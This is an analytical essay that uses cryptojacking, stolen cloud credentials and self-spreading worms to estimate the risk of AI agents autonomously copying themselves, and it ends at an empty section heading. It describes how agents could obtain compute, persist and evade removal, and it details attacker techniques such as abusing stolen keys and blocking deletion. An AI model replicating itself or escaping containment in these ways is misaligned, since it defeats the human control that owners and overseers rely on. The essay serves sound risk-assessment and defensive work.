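# What cryptojacking and cloud credential abuse reveal about autonomous AI replication

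## What do cryptojacking, stolen cloud credentials and AI replication have in common?

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without their permission. Much of it happens in the cloud, on machines that companies rent over the internet. A criminal who gets a customer's login credentials can start machines in the customer's name, keep the coins they produce and leave the customer with the bill. Some cryptojacking malware spreads by itself.

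AI replication is a newer worry. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions. A capable enough agent could start copies of itself on computers nobody meant it to have. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed models doing this on deliberately vulnerable test machines.

Cryptojacking miners and self-copying AI agents both need other people's computers, and both have to keep running somewhere after people start removing them. Security companies, cloud providers and prosecutors have documented for years how miners fare, while the evidence about self-copying AI comes mostly from laboratories. If the two cases are similar enough, the record on miners can provide rough bounds on the risk from self-copying AI.

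### Renting a computer, and proving who you are

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, describes a shared pool of computing resources that customers can obtain and release "with minimal management effort or service provider interaction". No salesperson has to approve the order, so a program can rent these resources as easily as a person can.

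The customer does need an account. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) asks for a valid email address and form of payment. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, it charges for a running machine by the hour or the second, with a minimum of 60 seconds. It normally sends the bill once a month, so a customer who checks only the bill could miss an unwanted machine for weeks.

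A cloud credential is a secret, such as an access key or a token, that lets whoever holds it rent or control computers in someone's account. AWS uses credentials to check who is making a request and whether they have permission. A thief with a copied key can act as the key's owner unless the account requires further proof of identity. How much the thief can do depends on whose key it is. The root user, which is created with the account, has full access to everything in it, and the account's ordinary permission rules cannot explicitly deny it anything. Other users can do only what those rules allow.

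Credentials also differ in how long they last. AWS's long-lived keys do not expire, so a key that an employee left in a public file two years ago still works unless somebody has cancelled it. Temporary credentials expire after a few minutes to several hours, and AWS strongly recommends them over long-lived keys for this reason. They reduce the risk but do not remove it, because a user with permission can keep requesting new ones. Also, when a customer gives temporary credentials to a rented machine, every application on that machine can use them, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. That includes an intruder's program, so breaking into a single machine can yield a credential for other parts of the account, within whatever permissions the customer gave that machine.

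### Quotas

A quota caps how much of a resource a customer may use, and it is the main automatic limit on the abuse of stolen credentials. Google Cloud says it uses quotas to keep access fair between customers and to smooth out sudden demand. Quotas also restrict thieves, because a request fails if it would take usage over the limit.

New cloud customers start with low limits on how much computing they can rent. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its China regions, lists a default of five virtual processors for standard machines and zero for the machine families with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Google Cloud gives new accounts and projects a GPU quota that covers all regions together, and some also have an overall cap on ordinary processors. Free trials may have even lower limits.

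The limits rise with use, and customers can ask for more. Google Cloud decides most of these requests automatically. It doesn't disclose its exact criteria, but they include how long the customer has been with the company, and it sometimes asks for payment in advance. An established company's credential is therefore worth much more to a thief than a new account, because years of legitimate use may already have raised the limits. AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas* describes limits that apply separately to each region, and most of Google Cloud's apply separately to each project, so a customer who reaches the limit in one region or project can often use more in another.

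### Who is supposed to notice?

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security between the provider and the customer. The provider protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. Customers protect what they put on top of these, which for a rented machine means the operating system, applications, firewall settings and permissions. A leaked key is usually the customer's responsibility.

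Under its contract, AWS holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether or not the customer authorised it, unless AWS has broken the agreement. AWS may suspend an account immediately on giving notice if it reasonably decides that the use poses a security risk or could be fraudulent, but the clause sets no deadline for doing so.

The cloud provider has much of the information needed to detect a theft, but the customer is responsible for catching it. The provider meters every machine and can compare one account with many others. However, it has promised not to look at customers' content beyond what running the service or obeying the law requires, and from outside, a theft can look like a legitimate rise in use. The customer knows what should be running and owes the money, but has to check what is actually running.

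### Why miners steal computing

Mining means running calculations for a cryptocurrency's network in return for coins. Anyone can mine honestly, but the servers and power typically cost more than the coins are worth, as Belak, of the cloud-security company Sysdig, points out. A thief can still profit by mining on someone else's servers, keeping the coins while the victim pays the costs.

In its *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report*, Sysdig traced about $8,100 in cryptocurrency to TeamTNT, a criminal group that targets cloud systems, and estimated the victims' bills at more than $430,000, or $53 for each dollar mined. The ratio is rough because it is based on ten cryptocurrency wallets, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* noted that the group may have had others that Sysdig did not find.

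A court case gives a much lower ratio. In August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced Charles O. Parks III to a year and a day in prison. In 2021 he had taken more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million in coins, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). That is about $3.50 of computing per dollar mined. The two ratios, 53 and 3.5, are too far apart for either to represent cryptojacking as a whole, and coin prices, the choice of coin and the type of machine could all affect the ratio. But both schemes would have lost money if the miners had paid for the computing. Cryptojackers have a motive to mine even this inefficiently because someone else pays the bill.

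Parks opened many accounts under various names and company affiliations rather than stealing anyone's credentials. He persuaded the providers to grant him higher levels of service and deflected their questions about odd usage and unpaid balances. Fraudulent sign-up is thus a second way to gain access to the same machines, and in this case the providers bore the financial loss.

He later boasted of spending ten days on a "crypto script" that he could run at scale. In a scripted campaign like his, software does the repetitive work while a person opens the accounts, picks the targets and decides whether to continue. A worm is malware that spreads from machine to machine without a human directing each step. Removing the person behind a scripted campaign stops it from growing, though machines already mining continue until someone turns them off, whereas removing a worm's author may not slow the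 worm at all.

### Two ways an AI agent could copy itself

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, defines autonomous replication as an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can in turn replicate across the internet. It breaks the task into four parts. The system has to obtain its own weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model), get itself running on new machines, find the money or computing power to keep the copies going, and hold on to those machines while evading human control.

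That list describes *weight-copying replication*, in which the new copy runs its own model on the new machine. In *agent-copying replication*, only the agent's program and instructions move, and the new copy calls a model hosted elsewhere, usually by a company that charges for each use. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay about agents of this second kind, puts the text files that define one such agent at about 50 kilobytes. The weights (the adjustable numbers inside a model) take up about a terabyte for a model with 500 billion parameters, or some twenty million times as much. Over a slow home connection, the agent would upload in about a second, even with its notes and history added, while the weights would take about nine days, though links between data centres are far faster.

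Both forms need a machine, a way into it, money or stolen access to keep running, and enough time before removal to make the next copy, but their other needs differ. The way in might be a stolen credential, a software flaw or a new account.

A weight-copying agent needs a machine with enough GPU memory to hold the model. Such a machine is expensive to rent, and a new AWS account may not be able to rent one until AWS raises the account's quota. The agent also needs time to move a large file and get the model working. But once the copy is running, no model provider can switch it off. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar research prototype, which runs its model on the GPUs of the machines it reaches.

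An agent-copying system can run on a small ordinary server, the sort that fits within a beginner's quota or that some hosts give away free. But each copy needs a working account with a model provider, legitimate or stolen, and the provider can close that account. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists closing accounts among several ways to shut such agents down, along with getting the host to turn off the server and cutting off the money, but adds that an agent could switch to another provider or to a model that anyone can download. According to the essay, the first difficulty will probably be noticing the agent at all, because from outside it resembles any other small web application that calls an AI model.

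AI replication resembles mining more closely in some ways than in others. Mining earns money by the hour, so even a few hours on a machine can turn a profit without a lasting foothold, and rival groups fight over every hour of access, according to Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining*. A self-copying agent benefits from a few hours only if that is long enough to make another copy, or to earn or steal the means to make one.

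### Speed, detection and containment

Three quantities make the comparison something one can measure.

*Speed of spread* is how quickly one foothold becomes several. For a stolen credential, it includes the delay before an attacker uses it and the time needed to get machines running. For a worm or an agent, it is the time each copy needs to produce the next.

*Detection latency* is the time from the first unauthorised action until someone who can respond knows about it. An unread alert does not count as detection, and a researcher's discovery counts only once the customer or provider learns of it. The security industry usually publishes a related figure, dwell time, which is the number of days from intrusion to discovery.

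*Time to containment* runs from that same first action until the spread has stopped and the intruder has lost access. It can be much longer than detection latency. Deleting a mining machine takes moments, but if the key used to start it still works, the thief can start another. Security people call any means by which an intruder keeps or regains access after a clean-up "persistence", and a second credential that the clean-up missed is enough. Copies that spread on their own make containment even harder because, according to Air and colleagues, such an agent can't be contained at a single point and every copy has to be removed.

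The three quantities meet in the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics. Here it means the average number of new copies that one copy makes before its removal. In the simplest case,

reproduction number = copies made per day × days before removal.

Suppose each copy makes one more every two days on average and lasts six days. The reproduction number is then three, and the population grows until it runs short of machines or money. If defenders remove each copy after a day and a half, the number falls to 0.75 and the population shrinks, although some copies still reproduce. Faster removal causes this decline even if defenders prevent no break-ins, so knowing how long cryptocurrency miners survive in other people's accounts is useful for studying AI replication.

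## How has malware spread by means of stolen cloud credentials?

Self-spreading malware can use a stolen credential to get onto the next machine, or it can only send the credential back to the criminals. GitHub, the code-hosting company that also runs the npm software registry, makes a similar distinction about recent attacks, in which malware stole credentials both to spread further and for later use. A worm that spread using stolen cloud credentials would move from one customer's account to another, and so would already do much of what people fear from a self-copying AI agent.

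None of ten worm campaigns between 2019 and 2026 used stolen cloud credentials to spread, although at least six collected them. The worms spread mainly through machines left open to the internet and stolen tokens for publishing software.

### Worms among exposed machines, 2019 to 2024

A container bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Docker, a popular system for running containers, can accept commands over a network, and some owners leave that channel open to the internet without a password. *Graboid*, published in October 2019 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a mining worm that spread among machines left open this way without needing or stealing credentials.

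Each copy of the worm downloaded a list of 2,034 exposed machines, more than half of them in China, and picked three at random. It installed the worm on one, stopped the miner on another and started a miner on the third. The infected machines so constantly switched each other's miners on and off that Unit 42 could not tell whether this was a disguise or just bad design. The attackers supplied the list of targets and put the worm's containers on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made containers. After that, the worm spread and controlled the miners automatically.

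The number of machines the worm infected is uncertain, because the figure of more than 2,000 in Unit 42's summary is the length of the worm's target list. In Unit 42's simulation, 30% of the targets failed, each copy tried a new target every 100 seconds, and the worm reached the remaining 1,400 machines in about an hour. Under those assumptions, the number of infected machines at first doubles about every two minutes, then levels off as the list runs out. Defenders who took a day to respond would be acting after the worm had reached every machine it could.

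Docker removed the containers from its library after Unit 42 reported them, so the worm could no longer download them to infect new machines. Unit 42 does not say how long the worm had been running by then. The main container had more than 10,000 downloads, about five times the number of targets, so some machines had probably downloaded it repeatedly.

TeamTNT, the group whose victims' bills Sysdig later estimated, ran a worm that also stole credentials. Cado Security's *Team TNT* (August 2020) describes it as the first worm Cado had seen steal AWS credentials. It too looked for open Docker machines. Once on a machine, it started a miner and sent any AWS key files it found to the group's server. One mining service listed 119 infected systems. The two wallets Cado traced had earned only about $300, but TeamTNT was also running other campaigns.

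Cado tested what TeamTNT did with stolen keys by sending the group honeytokens, which are credentials that look valid and are planted to see who uses them and how soon. Nobody had used them by the time Cado published, so Cado concluded that the group either went through its stolen keys by hand or had automation that wasn't working. The test was short and covered only a few keys, but the worm was clearly spreading without using stolen keys.

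TeamTNT did spread its malware with another kind of credential, the SSH key, which lets its holder log in to a particular server but not rent new ones. Aqua Security, a cloud-security company, found a TeamTNT program that used any SSH keys on an infected server to reach and infect others on the same network, and noted that the group had often done this before.

By June 2023, similar tools were looking for credentials to the three largest clouds. Delamotte, Ahl and Bohannon report in *Cloudy With a Chance of Credentials* that versions from 15 June contained code for collecting Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure credentials but never ran it, while versions from 26 June ran it. Vijayan reports that Delamotte, of the security company SentinelOne, told Dark Reading that only the collecting was automatic for those two clouds and that a person probably did whatever came next.

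It is uncertain who ran this campaign. Delamotte and colleagues noted its resemblance to TeamTNT's work but warned that anyone can adapt such scripts. In its *Threat Alert*, Aqua Security was more confident that TeamTNT was responsible. Aqua had found the worm while the worm's makers were still testing it, through a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers.

Aqua Security then got into the worm's control server, where it could watch infected machines report in. *TeamTNT Reemerged with New Aggressive Cloud Campaign* counts 196 infected machines in seven days. That is at most about 1.2 new infections an hour, although the report's introduction gives a rate of at least two. The worm was searching much faster than it was spreading. One honeypot recorded 440 scans in two weeks, or about 1.3 an hour, so a newly exposed machine would typically be scanned within an hour. A shortage of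 exposed machines probably limited the worm's spread more than its speed did.

Aqua reported the accounts behind the malicious containers to Docker Hub, but similar campaigns continued. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a monitoring software company, found a close imitation still active at the end of January 2024. Its operators tried to use stolen cloud credentials to create new users in victims' accounts, which would help them keep their access but would not infect anyone else. They had also accidentally exposed a list of their victims, which Datadog passed to the cloud providers. In October 2024, Aqua Security's *TeamTNT's Docker Gatling Gun Campaign* described the group preparing another attack on open Docker machines with a worm and miners. This time the group was also renting out its victims' computers.

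### Shai-Hulud and the npm registry

Programmers download ready-made pieces of JavaScript code, called packages, from npm. Developers can publish packages there using a token, which works like a password for software. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen tokens to spread.

NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the country's cybersecurity agency, describes how a worm spread through npm. The worm searched a developer's machine for credentials, logged in to npm as that developer and added itself to other packages. Anyone who installed one of those packages could become the next victim. The worm also looked for cloud credentials, though it could spread without them. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft credentials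 among the worm's targets.

People still had to make the first break-in. According to incident responders at the security company Sygnia, cited in IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), they usually trick the maintainer of a popular package into giving up a login or exploit a weakness in how the package is released.

Eriksen wrote *S1ngularity/nx attackers strike again* for the security company Aikido on the day it learned of the worm. The first reports had listed 40 infected packages, and he added 147 more. He attributed the worm to the people who had attacked Nx, a software-development tool, that August. They had reused much of the same method, but this time the malware spread by itself.

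Later totals look much higher, mostly because of differences in what was counted. CISA and GitHub both give more than 500 packages. Briefly's news digest *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 infected versions, which fits Eriksen's running total better.

The registry could act against every copy at once. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub reports that it removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. It argues that the worm "could have enabled an endless stream of attacks" without this response. GitHub is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible because every new infected package had to pass through a registry that GitHub controls. A worm moving between customers of several clouds would not have to pass through any one company's system.

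The blocks did not keep a new version out for long. Fortinet, a security company, dates the first report of "Shai-Hulud 2.0" to 24 November 2025. According to the security-news site BeyondMachines, the new version infected packages from Zapier, PostHog and Postman, among others, and hundreds of supporting libraries. In December, GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) announced a plan for "staged publishing", in which a new release waits until the package's owner approves it with a second proof of identity. This would require a person to take part in publishing, which the worm had automated.

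### TeamPCP and the copycats of 2026

Several of the 2026 attacks trace back to TeamPCP, a loose criminal group that became prominent in late 2025. It may have grown out of cryptojacking. Mascellino (2026), in *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation*, reports that the security company Oligo linked the group to mining infrastructure from 2020.

In March 2026 TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, a program that connects users to more than 100 AI models. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the attack harvested cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations (cited in Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*). On 20 March, Eriksen detected a new npm worm, which BeyondMachines' *TeamPCP Hackers Deploys CanisterWorm Supply Chain Malware via Compromised NPM Packages* attributes to the group. TeamPCP's members did a lot by hand, including extorting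 their victims and announcing a partnership with a ransomware gang to make money from stolen data.

*PCPJack*, by SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, describes a rival worm, found on 28 April 2026, that deleted TeamPCP's tools from infected machines before installing its own. It spread by itself through exposed services, known flaws in web software and stolen SSH keys, and its operator could redirect its search for targets by sending it a message. The worm stole cloud credentials but did not mine cryptocurrency, which SentinelLABS considered a stark departure for this type of attack. The operator probably planned to sell the stolen credentials or use them for fraud, spam or extortion.

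In May someone published the source code of a third version of Shai-Hulud. TeamPCP soon offered $1,000 for the largest attack using it, measured by downloads of the infected packages. Krebs quotes the security firm Dataminr's view that the prize was really a way to recruit people and buy access. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* describes ChainDrop, the year's largest npm worm, as one of the copycats that followed.

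That worm, ChainDrop, appeared on 4 August. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) gives a timeline of its start. The attackers controlled a GitHub account belonging to the maintainer of Keyv, a widely used package for storing data. The earliest malicious change was made at 09:02 UTC. Six minutes later, a comment from the same account warned, "Do not merge or publish", until somebody had investigated. But the infected version of Keyv was published at 09:35, and ten more infected packages had followed by 10:28.

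The attackers appear to have directed these early releases themselves, but after that the copies could spread without their help. Unit 42 found that a copy with a stolen npm token would look up every package the token's owner could publish, infect each one and release it as the latest version. The packages still worked, so a developer who installed one might not notice the infection.

By the next day, Muncaster (2026) reported more than 430 infected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, and the totals kept rising as researchers found more. CSA Singapore's government advisory, *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), gives over 1,300 infected versions, while the security company Integrity360 gives 2,251 versions of 452 packages.

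The two billion monthly installs measure how popular these packages normally are. The worm could infect a project only if the project downloaded one of the infected versions and let it run. Unit 42 detected ChainDrop running in ten separate environments. The true number is surely higher, because Unit 42 sees only part of the internet, but no public count of victims is close to two billion.

Datadog published its warning the same day. That afternoon, the people behind the worm registered a new internet address for stolen data and switched the existing copies over to it. Unit 42 saw the first connection to the new address within the hour. It also found that the attackers had registered the original addresses on 22 May, more than ten weeks before the attack, so the hours of automatic spread depended on a good deal of earlier human work.

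According to Datadog's analysis, ChainDrop could use a stolen npm token to spread only if the token allowed publishing without a second proof of identity. A registry that stopped issuing such tokens would close that route, though the worm could also write itself into GitHub projects.

On 26 August, Australian police charged two alleged TeamPCP members with a combined 14 offences, according to Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports that the group's attacks affected more than 1,000 organisations, and Waqas (2026), in *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks*, reports that they exposed over 500,000 credentials. No court has yet tested these allegations.

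The published code remained in circulation after the arrests. In September, a known Shai-Hulud program appeared in four npm releases after a gap of 111 days (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). On 8 October, a variant infected the Tensorlake package, and npm had withdrawn the infected version by the next day (Cross, 2026, *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*). The variant also searched for AWS credentials and the settings of Anthropic's Claude. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) reports that such worms went from novel to ordinary during the year.

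### Why cloud credentials have been loot

| Campaign | What carried the copies | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graboid, 2019 | Open Docker machines | Supplied the target list and the containers |
| TeamTNT, 2020 | Open Docker machines | Probably sorted the stolen AWS keys |
| TeamTNT or an imitator, 2023 | Open Docker machines and similar services | Probably did everything after the theft of Google and Microsoft credentials |
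| TeamTNT, 2024 | Open Docker machines | Rented out victims' computers |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Publishing tokens | Took over the first account |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Publishing tokens | Took over the first account |
| CanisterWorm, March 2026 | Infected npm packages | Extorted TeamPCP's victims |
| PCPJack, April 2026 | Exposed services, web flaws, SSH keys | Could redirect the search for targets |
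| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Publishing and GitHub tokens | Steered the first releases, changed the control address |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Publishing tokens | Gained the first foothold |

The middle column lists no keys to cloud accounts. Malware that spreads on its own from one cloud account to another is rare at best. The ten campaigns suggest that criminals have not needed it, but they don't prove that nobody has done it, because researchers mostly write about the malware they catch.

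A few of the worms came close to spreading through stolen cloud credentials. PCPJack used access tokens found inside a victim's cluster, a group of machines managed together, to get into other containers there, but this kept it within one organisation. ChainDrop used cloud credentials to open the stores where companies keep their other passwords and keys. A publishing token in one of those stores might have helped it spread, though Datadog does not report that this happened. GitHub tokens are borderline cloud credentials because they can start jobs on build machines, which are rented computers of a sort. ChainDrop used such jobs to read a project's secrets.

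The worms probably took other routes partly because a cloud key opens one customer's account, whereas a publishing token for a popular package can let a worm reach everyone who installs it. To keep spreading between cloud accounts, a worm would also have to find a key to someone else's account in each one it entered, and many accounts probably hold only their own keys. Thieves do use stolen keys to start machines, as in a mining campaign against AWS customers in November 2025, but running miners in one account does not give them access to another.

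Someone also has to work out what each stolen cloud key permits. Cado's unused honeytokens and Delamotte's account of the 2023 campaign both suggest that people were doing this work. A capable AI agent might be able to do it without human help, so the absence of such worms so far is only weak evidence that AI agents could not spread this way.

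## How fast does a stolen credential become running computers?

To turn a leaked cloud key into running computers, a thief has to find the key, learn what it permits, and start the machines. Finding it can take from under a minute to several months, depending on where the owner left it. In a large mining campaign against AWS customers in November 2025, the other two steps took less than ten minutes.

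### Planting keys to see who takes them

Researchers measure how quickly attackers find leaked credentials by planting honeytokens, which are decoy credentials like those Cado once fed to TeamTNT. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) calls leaking keys on purpose a genre of its own and lists examples going back to 2020.

Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* describes a test that ran from January to May 2023. Orca, a cloud-security company, planted AWS keys in nine kinds of place. The keys were valid but gave access to nothing of interest, and any use of one alerted the researchers. Somebody used a key within two minutes of Orca planting it on GitHub.

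People took much longer to find and use keys left in other places. Orca put keys in 13 public storage buckets (online folders), and visitors found only one of the buckets without help. Orca then posted the names of nine buckets on public websites. The first visitor came within an hour, and somebody used a key within about eight hours. Keys inside containers in Amazon's container library were still unused after two months, when Orca mentioned one of the containers in a public question. The first use came after four months.

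Orca also left keys on a web page, in two open databases and on a server that accepted any password. Visitors reached all four within three hours, but nobody used the keys. On the server, intruders tried hundreds of times to install miners and other malware. They already had a computer to mine on, which may be why they ignored the key.

Clutch Security (2024) ran a similar test on code libraries and forums and found that thieves used some keys in under a minute. The table compares its results, as reported in Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), with Orca's.

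| Where the key was | First use in the test by Orca Security | First use in Clutch's test, from Help Net Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 2 minutes | Minutes |
| Docker Hub | None | Minutes |
| AWS storage buckets | 8 hours, once advertised | Not tested |
| PyPI (Python code), Pastebin, Postman | Not tested | Hours |
| GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit and others | Not tested | 1 to 5 days |
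| Amazon's container library | 4 months | Not tested |
| npm, private GitHub snippets | Not tested | None |

Much of the difference comes from how easily a program can search each place. GitHub lists every new public project, so a thief's software can read them as they appear. AWS has no public list of buckets, so thieves have to guess names, which they do with some care. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) found that buckets named after companies attracted the most scanning and abuse. In eight cases, intruders followed login instructions that the researchers had left in the buckets.

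Nobody took the key Orca left on Docker Hub, and Orca thought this was because a thief would have to download each container to look inside it. But the following year, a key Clutch left there was taken within minutes. Perhaps thieves had started scanning Docker Hub in the meantime, or perhaps they missed Orca's one container by chance. The results for npm also conflict. Clutch saw no use of its key, while ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a first use in under a minute. GitHub was the only site where keys were used quickly in every test. In another test, by Truffle Security, a key on GitHub was used 43 times in its first hour, compared with twice on GitLab and not at all in 48 hours on Bitbucket, a third code-hosting site.

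These times probably overstate the typical thief's speed. Dozens of parties watch GitHub, so the first use of a key shows how fast the quickest of them is, and that party may not be a thief. Orca traced some of the activity to GitGuardian, a security company, and SANS Internet Storm Center points out that entire companies exist to scan for leaked credentials. Most of the requests Orca recorded only checked whether the key worked and what it could access.

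Some leaked keys go unabused for a long time, or at least nobody notices any abuse. Sysdig describes administrator keys belonging to the US agency CISA that were public for six months with no sign of compromise. Of the 2,903 still-working leaked AWS keys that Truffle Security could date, half were more than five years old.

A newer experiment measured the time from when a thief read a key to when it was first used. For *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), the security blog CyberDesserts left keys on an exposed AI server for five days in May 2026. In six cases the first use came roughly 30 to 105 seconds after the theft, and in a seventh it took 37 minutes. Often one machine took the key and another tried it, too quickly for a person to have passed it along. Somebody was still testing one of the keys 17 hours after the blog shut the server down.

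### EleKtra-Leak

Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* describes a 2023 experiment that could show how long an attacker takes to start a machine, which a honeytoken that gives no access can't. Unit 42, which was watching a mining operation it called EleKtra-Leak, created new AWS accounts, gave their keys generous permissions and leaked the keys on GitHub.

The miners appeared to keep a list of AWS accounts that leaked keys suspiciously often, and to skip those accounts. This forced Unit 42 to keep making new ones. It also suggests that other honeytoken tests may miss the more careful thieves.

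The miners used a key within five minutes of its exposure. AWS restricted the key sooner, within two minutes, which would have stopped the attack, so Unit 42 lifted the restrictions to see what the miners would do. The miners' software made more than 400 requests in seven minutes as it surveyed the account and started large machines in one region after another. The five and seven minutes add up to about 12 minutes from exposure to machines running in many regions, though the two timings may not come from the same run.

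That figure applies only to keys that AWS fails to catch, and the attackers evidently had some. Unit 42 monitored the mining pool they used and counted 474 separate miners between 30 August and 6 October 2023, each probably a rented AWS machine. Unit 42 believes the operation had been running since at least December 2020.

### The AWS mining campaign of November 2025

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes in unusual detail a campaign that used stolen keys to mine cryptocurrency. The campaign began on 2 November 2025 and hit multiple customers. The attackers started with keys that had almost all of an administrator's permissions. AWS does not say how they got the keys, only that they did not exploit a flaw in its services.

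The attackers worked from an outside hosting company and used scripts throughout. They first looked up the account's quotas to learn how many machines they could start. Then they tested their permissions with an option that checks a request without carrying it out, which cost nothing and made them harder to notice. Miners were running within ten minutes of the first access.

The scripts created dozens of container clusters, sometimes more than 50 in a single attack, and ran miners in them. At the same time, they set up 14 groups of ordinary rented machines. Each group was to start with 20 machines and could grow automatically to 999.

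In theory, that comes to 280 machines at the start and nearly 14,000 at most. AWS does not report that any account came close to the maximum. Once the groups had used up their quota, the attackers started more machines directly to consume the account's remaining quota. The number of machines they got from each account therefore depended more on its quota than on their speed.

Some of the groups requested GPU machines from the spare capacity that AWS sells separately from its standard machines. The attackers used both kinds to get the most out of the account's quotas.

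Each mining container started from a packaged file called a container image, which dated from 29 October, four days before the campaign. The image had been downloaded more than 100,000 times by the time Docker Hub removed it. The number of victims must be far smaller, because one attack could download the image hundreds of times. In AWS's example, the attackers requested ten containers at a time. If they requested ten in each of 50 clusters, and every container downloaded its own copy, one attack would account for 500 downloads, and 200 such attacks would reach 100,000.

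The attackers also switched on an AWS setting that blocks machines from being deleted, which is meant to protect customers from accidents. Responders had to switch it off before they could delete a miner, and it could also defeat automatic clean-up tools. AWS calls the technique novel but does not say how much extra mining time the attackers gained from it.

The attackers also left behind a small program that anyone on the internet could trigger without logging in. They created a new user with its own key and full access to AWS's email service, apparently for sending phishing messages. Both could remain after a clean-up that only deleted the miners and cancelled the stolen key.

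GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, flagged the stolen keys because someone was using them from an unfamiliar network to make requests that were unusual for the account. It also detected connections to known mining addresses. AWS's engineers identified the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts, a comparison no single customer could have made. AWS says it alerted customers quickly but gives no times, and it has an interest in making its product look good.

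### Intrusions in which AI did much of the work

Ordinary scripts were enough for the November campaign. Later that month, an intruder who probably had an AI model's help broke into another AWS account. Brucato and Clark's *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026) describes the attack, which their company, Sysdig, observed on 28 November.

The intruder found a key in a public storage bucket. Unlike the keys in the mining campaign, it had only limited permissions. Eight minutes later the intruder had administrator access, despite first targeting a user who was named as an administrator but wasn't one. The intruder eventually used 19 identities in the account, so cancelling any one of them would not have ended the intrusion.

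The intruder then turned to LLMjacking, using stolen credentials to run AI models at the account owner's expense. After that, the intruder tried five times to start a very large GPU machine and failed because AWS had none available. A smaller one, at $32.77 an hour, started, but the intruder shut it down after five minutes for unknown reasons. An AI agent trying to copy its own weights could run into the same shortage. The machine that started had only 320 gigabytes of GPU memory, about a third of what a model with a terabyte of weights needs.

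The evidence of AI use is circumstantial. The intruder produced careful, well-annotated code within minutes, and one script referred to a code repository that does not exist. The intruder also tried to enter accounts outside the victim's organisation, including one whose number was the digits in ascending order. People make mistakes like these too, but the combination looks like a language model's work.

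*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes the first intrusion led by an AI agent that Sysdig had captured. On 10 May 2026, an attacker exploited a known flaw in an internet-exposed copy of marimo, a programming tool, and took two cloud credentials. An agent then used them to reach another server and copy a database.

The attack took about 69 minutes by the times Clark lists, from 18:23 to 19:32, although he puts it at under an hour. The attacker began collecting credentials within 30 seconds of connecting, but the first request to AWS came more than an hour later, and nothing visible happened for most of that time. The agent finished less than six minutes after that first request.

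Clark attributes the attack to an agent partly because the attacker guessed at the contents of a database it had no information about. The commands also included a stray planning note in Chinese, "See what else we can do", and arrived from six internet addresses faster than a person could have sent them. He argues that agents mainly reduce the work such attacks take, since nobody has to write a plan for each target. This attack started no new machines, so it provides little evidence of how fast an agent could obtain computing power.

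Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed the largest theft in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems earlier in the year. According to CyberInsider, the attacker then used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to build and launch a credential-theft operation in less than six hours. Techzine reports that the AI agents stole thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. The agents also fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

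This case is closer to self-spreading through cloud accounts than the worms were, because the attacker used one victim's cloud as a base for stealing other organisations' credentials. But a person broke in first and set the goal, and the agents stole credentials rather than copying themselves.

Google soon described more attacks of this kind. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on "machine-speed intrusions" by criminals using AI agents designed for security testing. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said attackers were increasingly turning to groups of autonomous agents.

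### From one key to many copies

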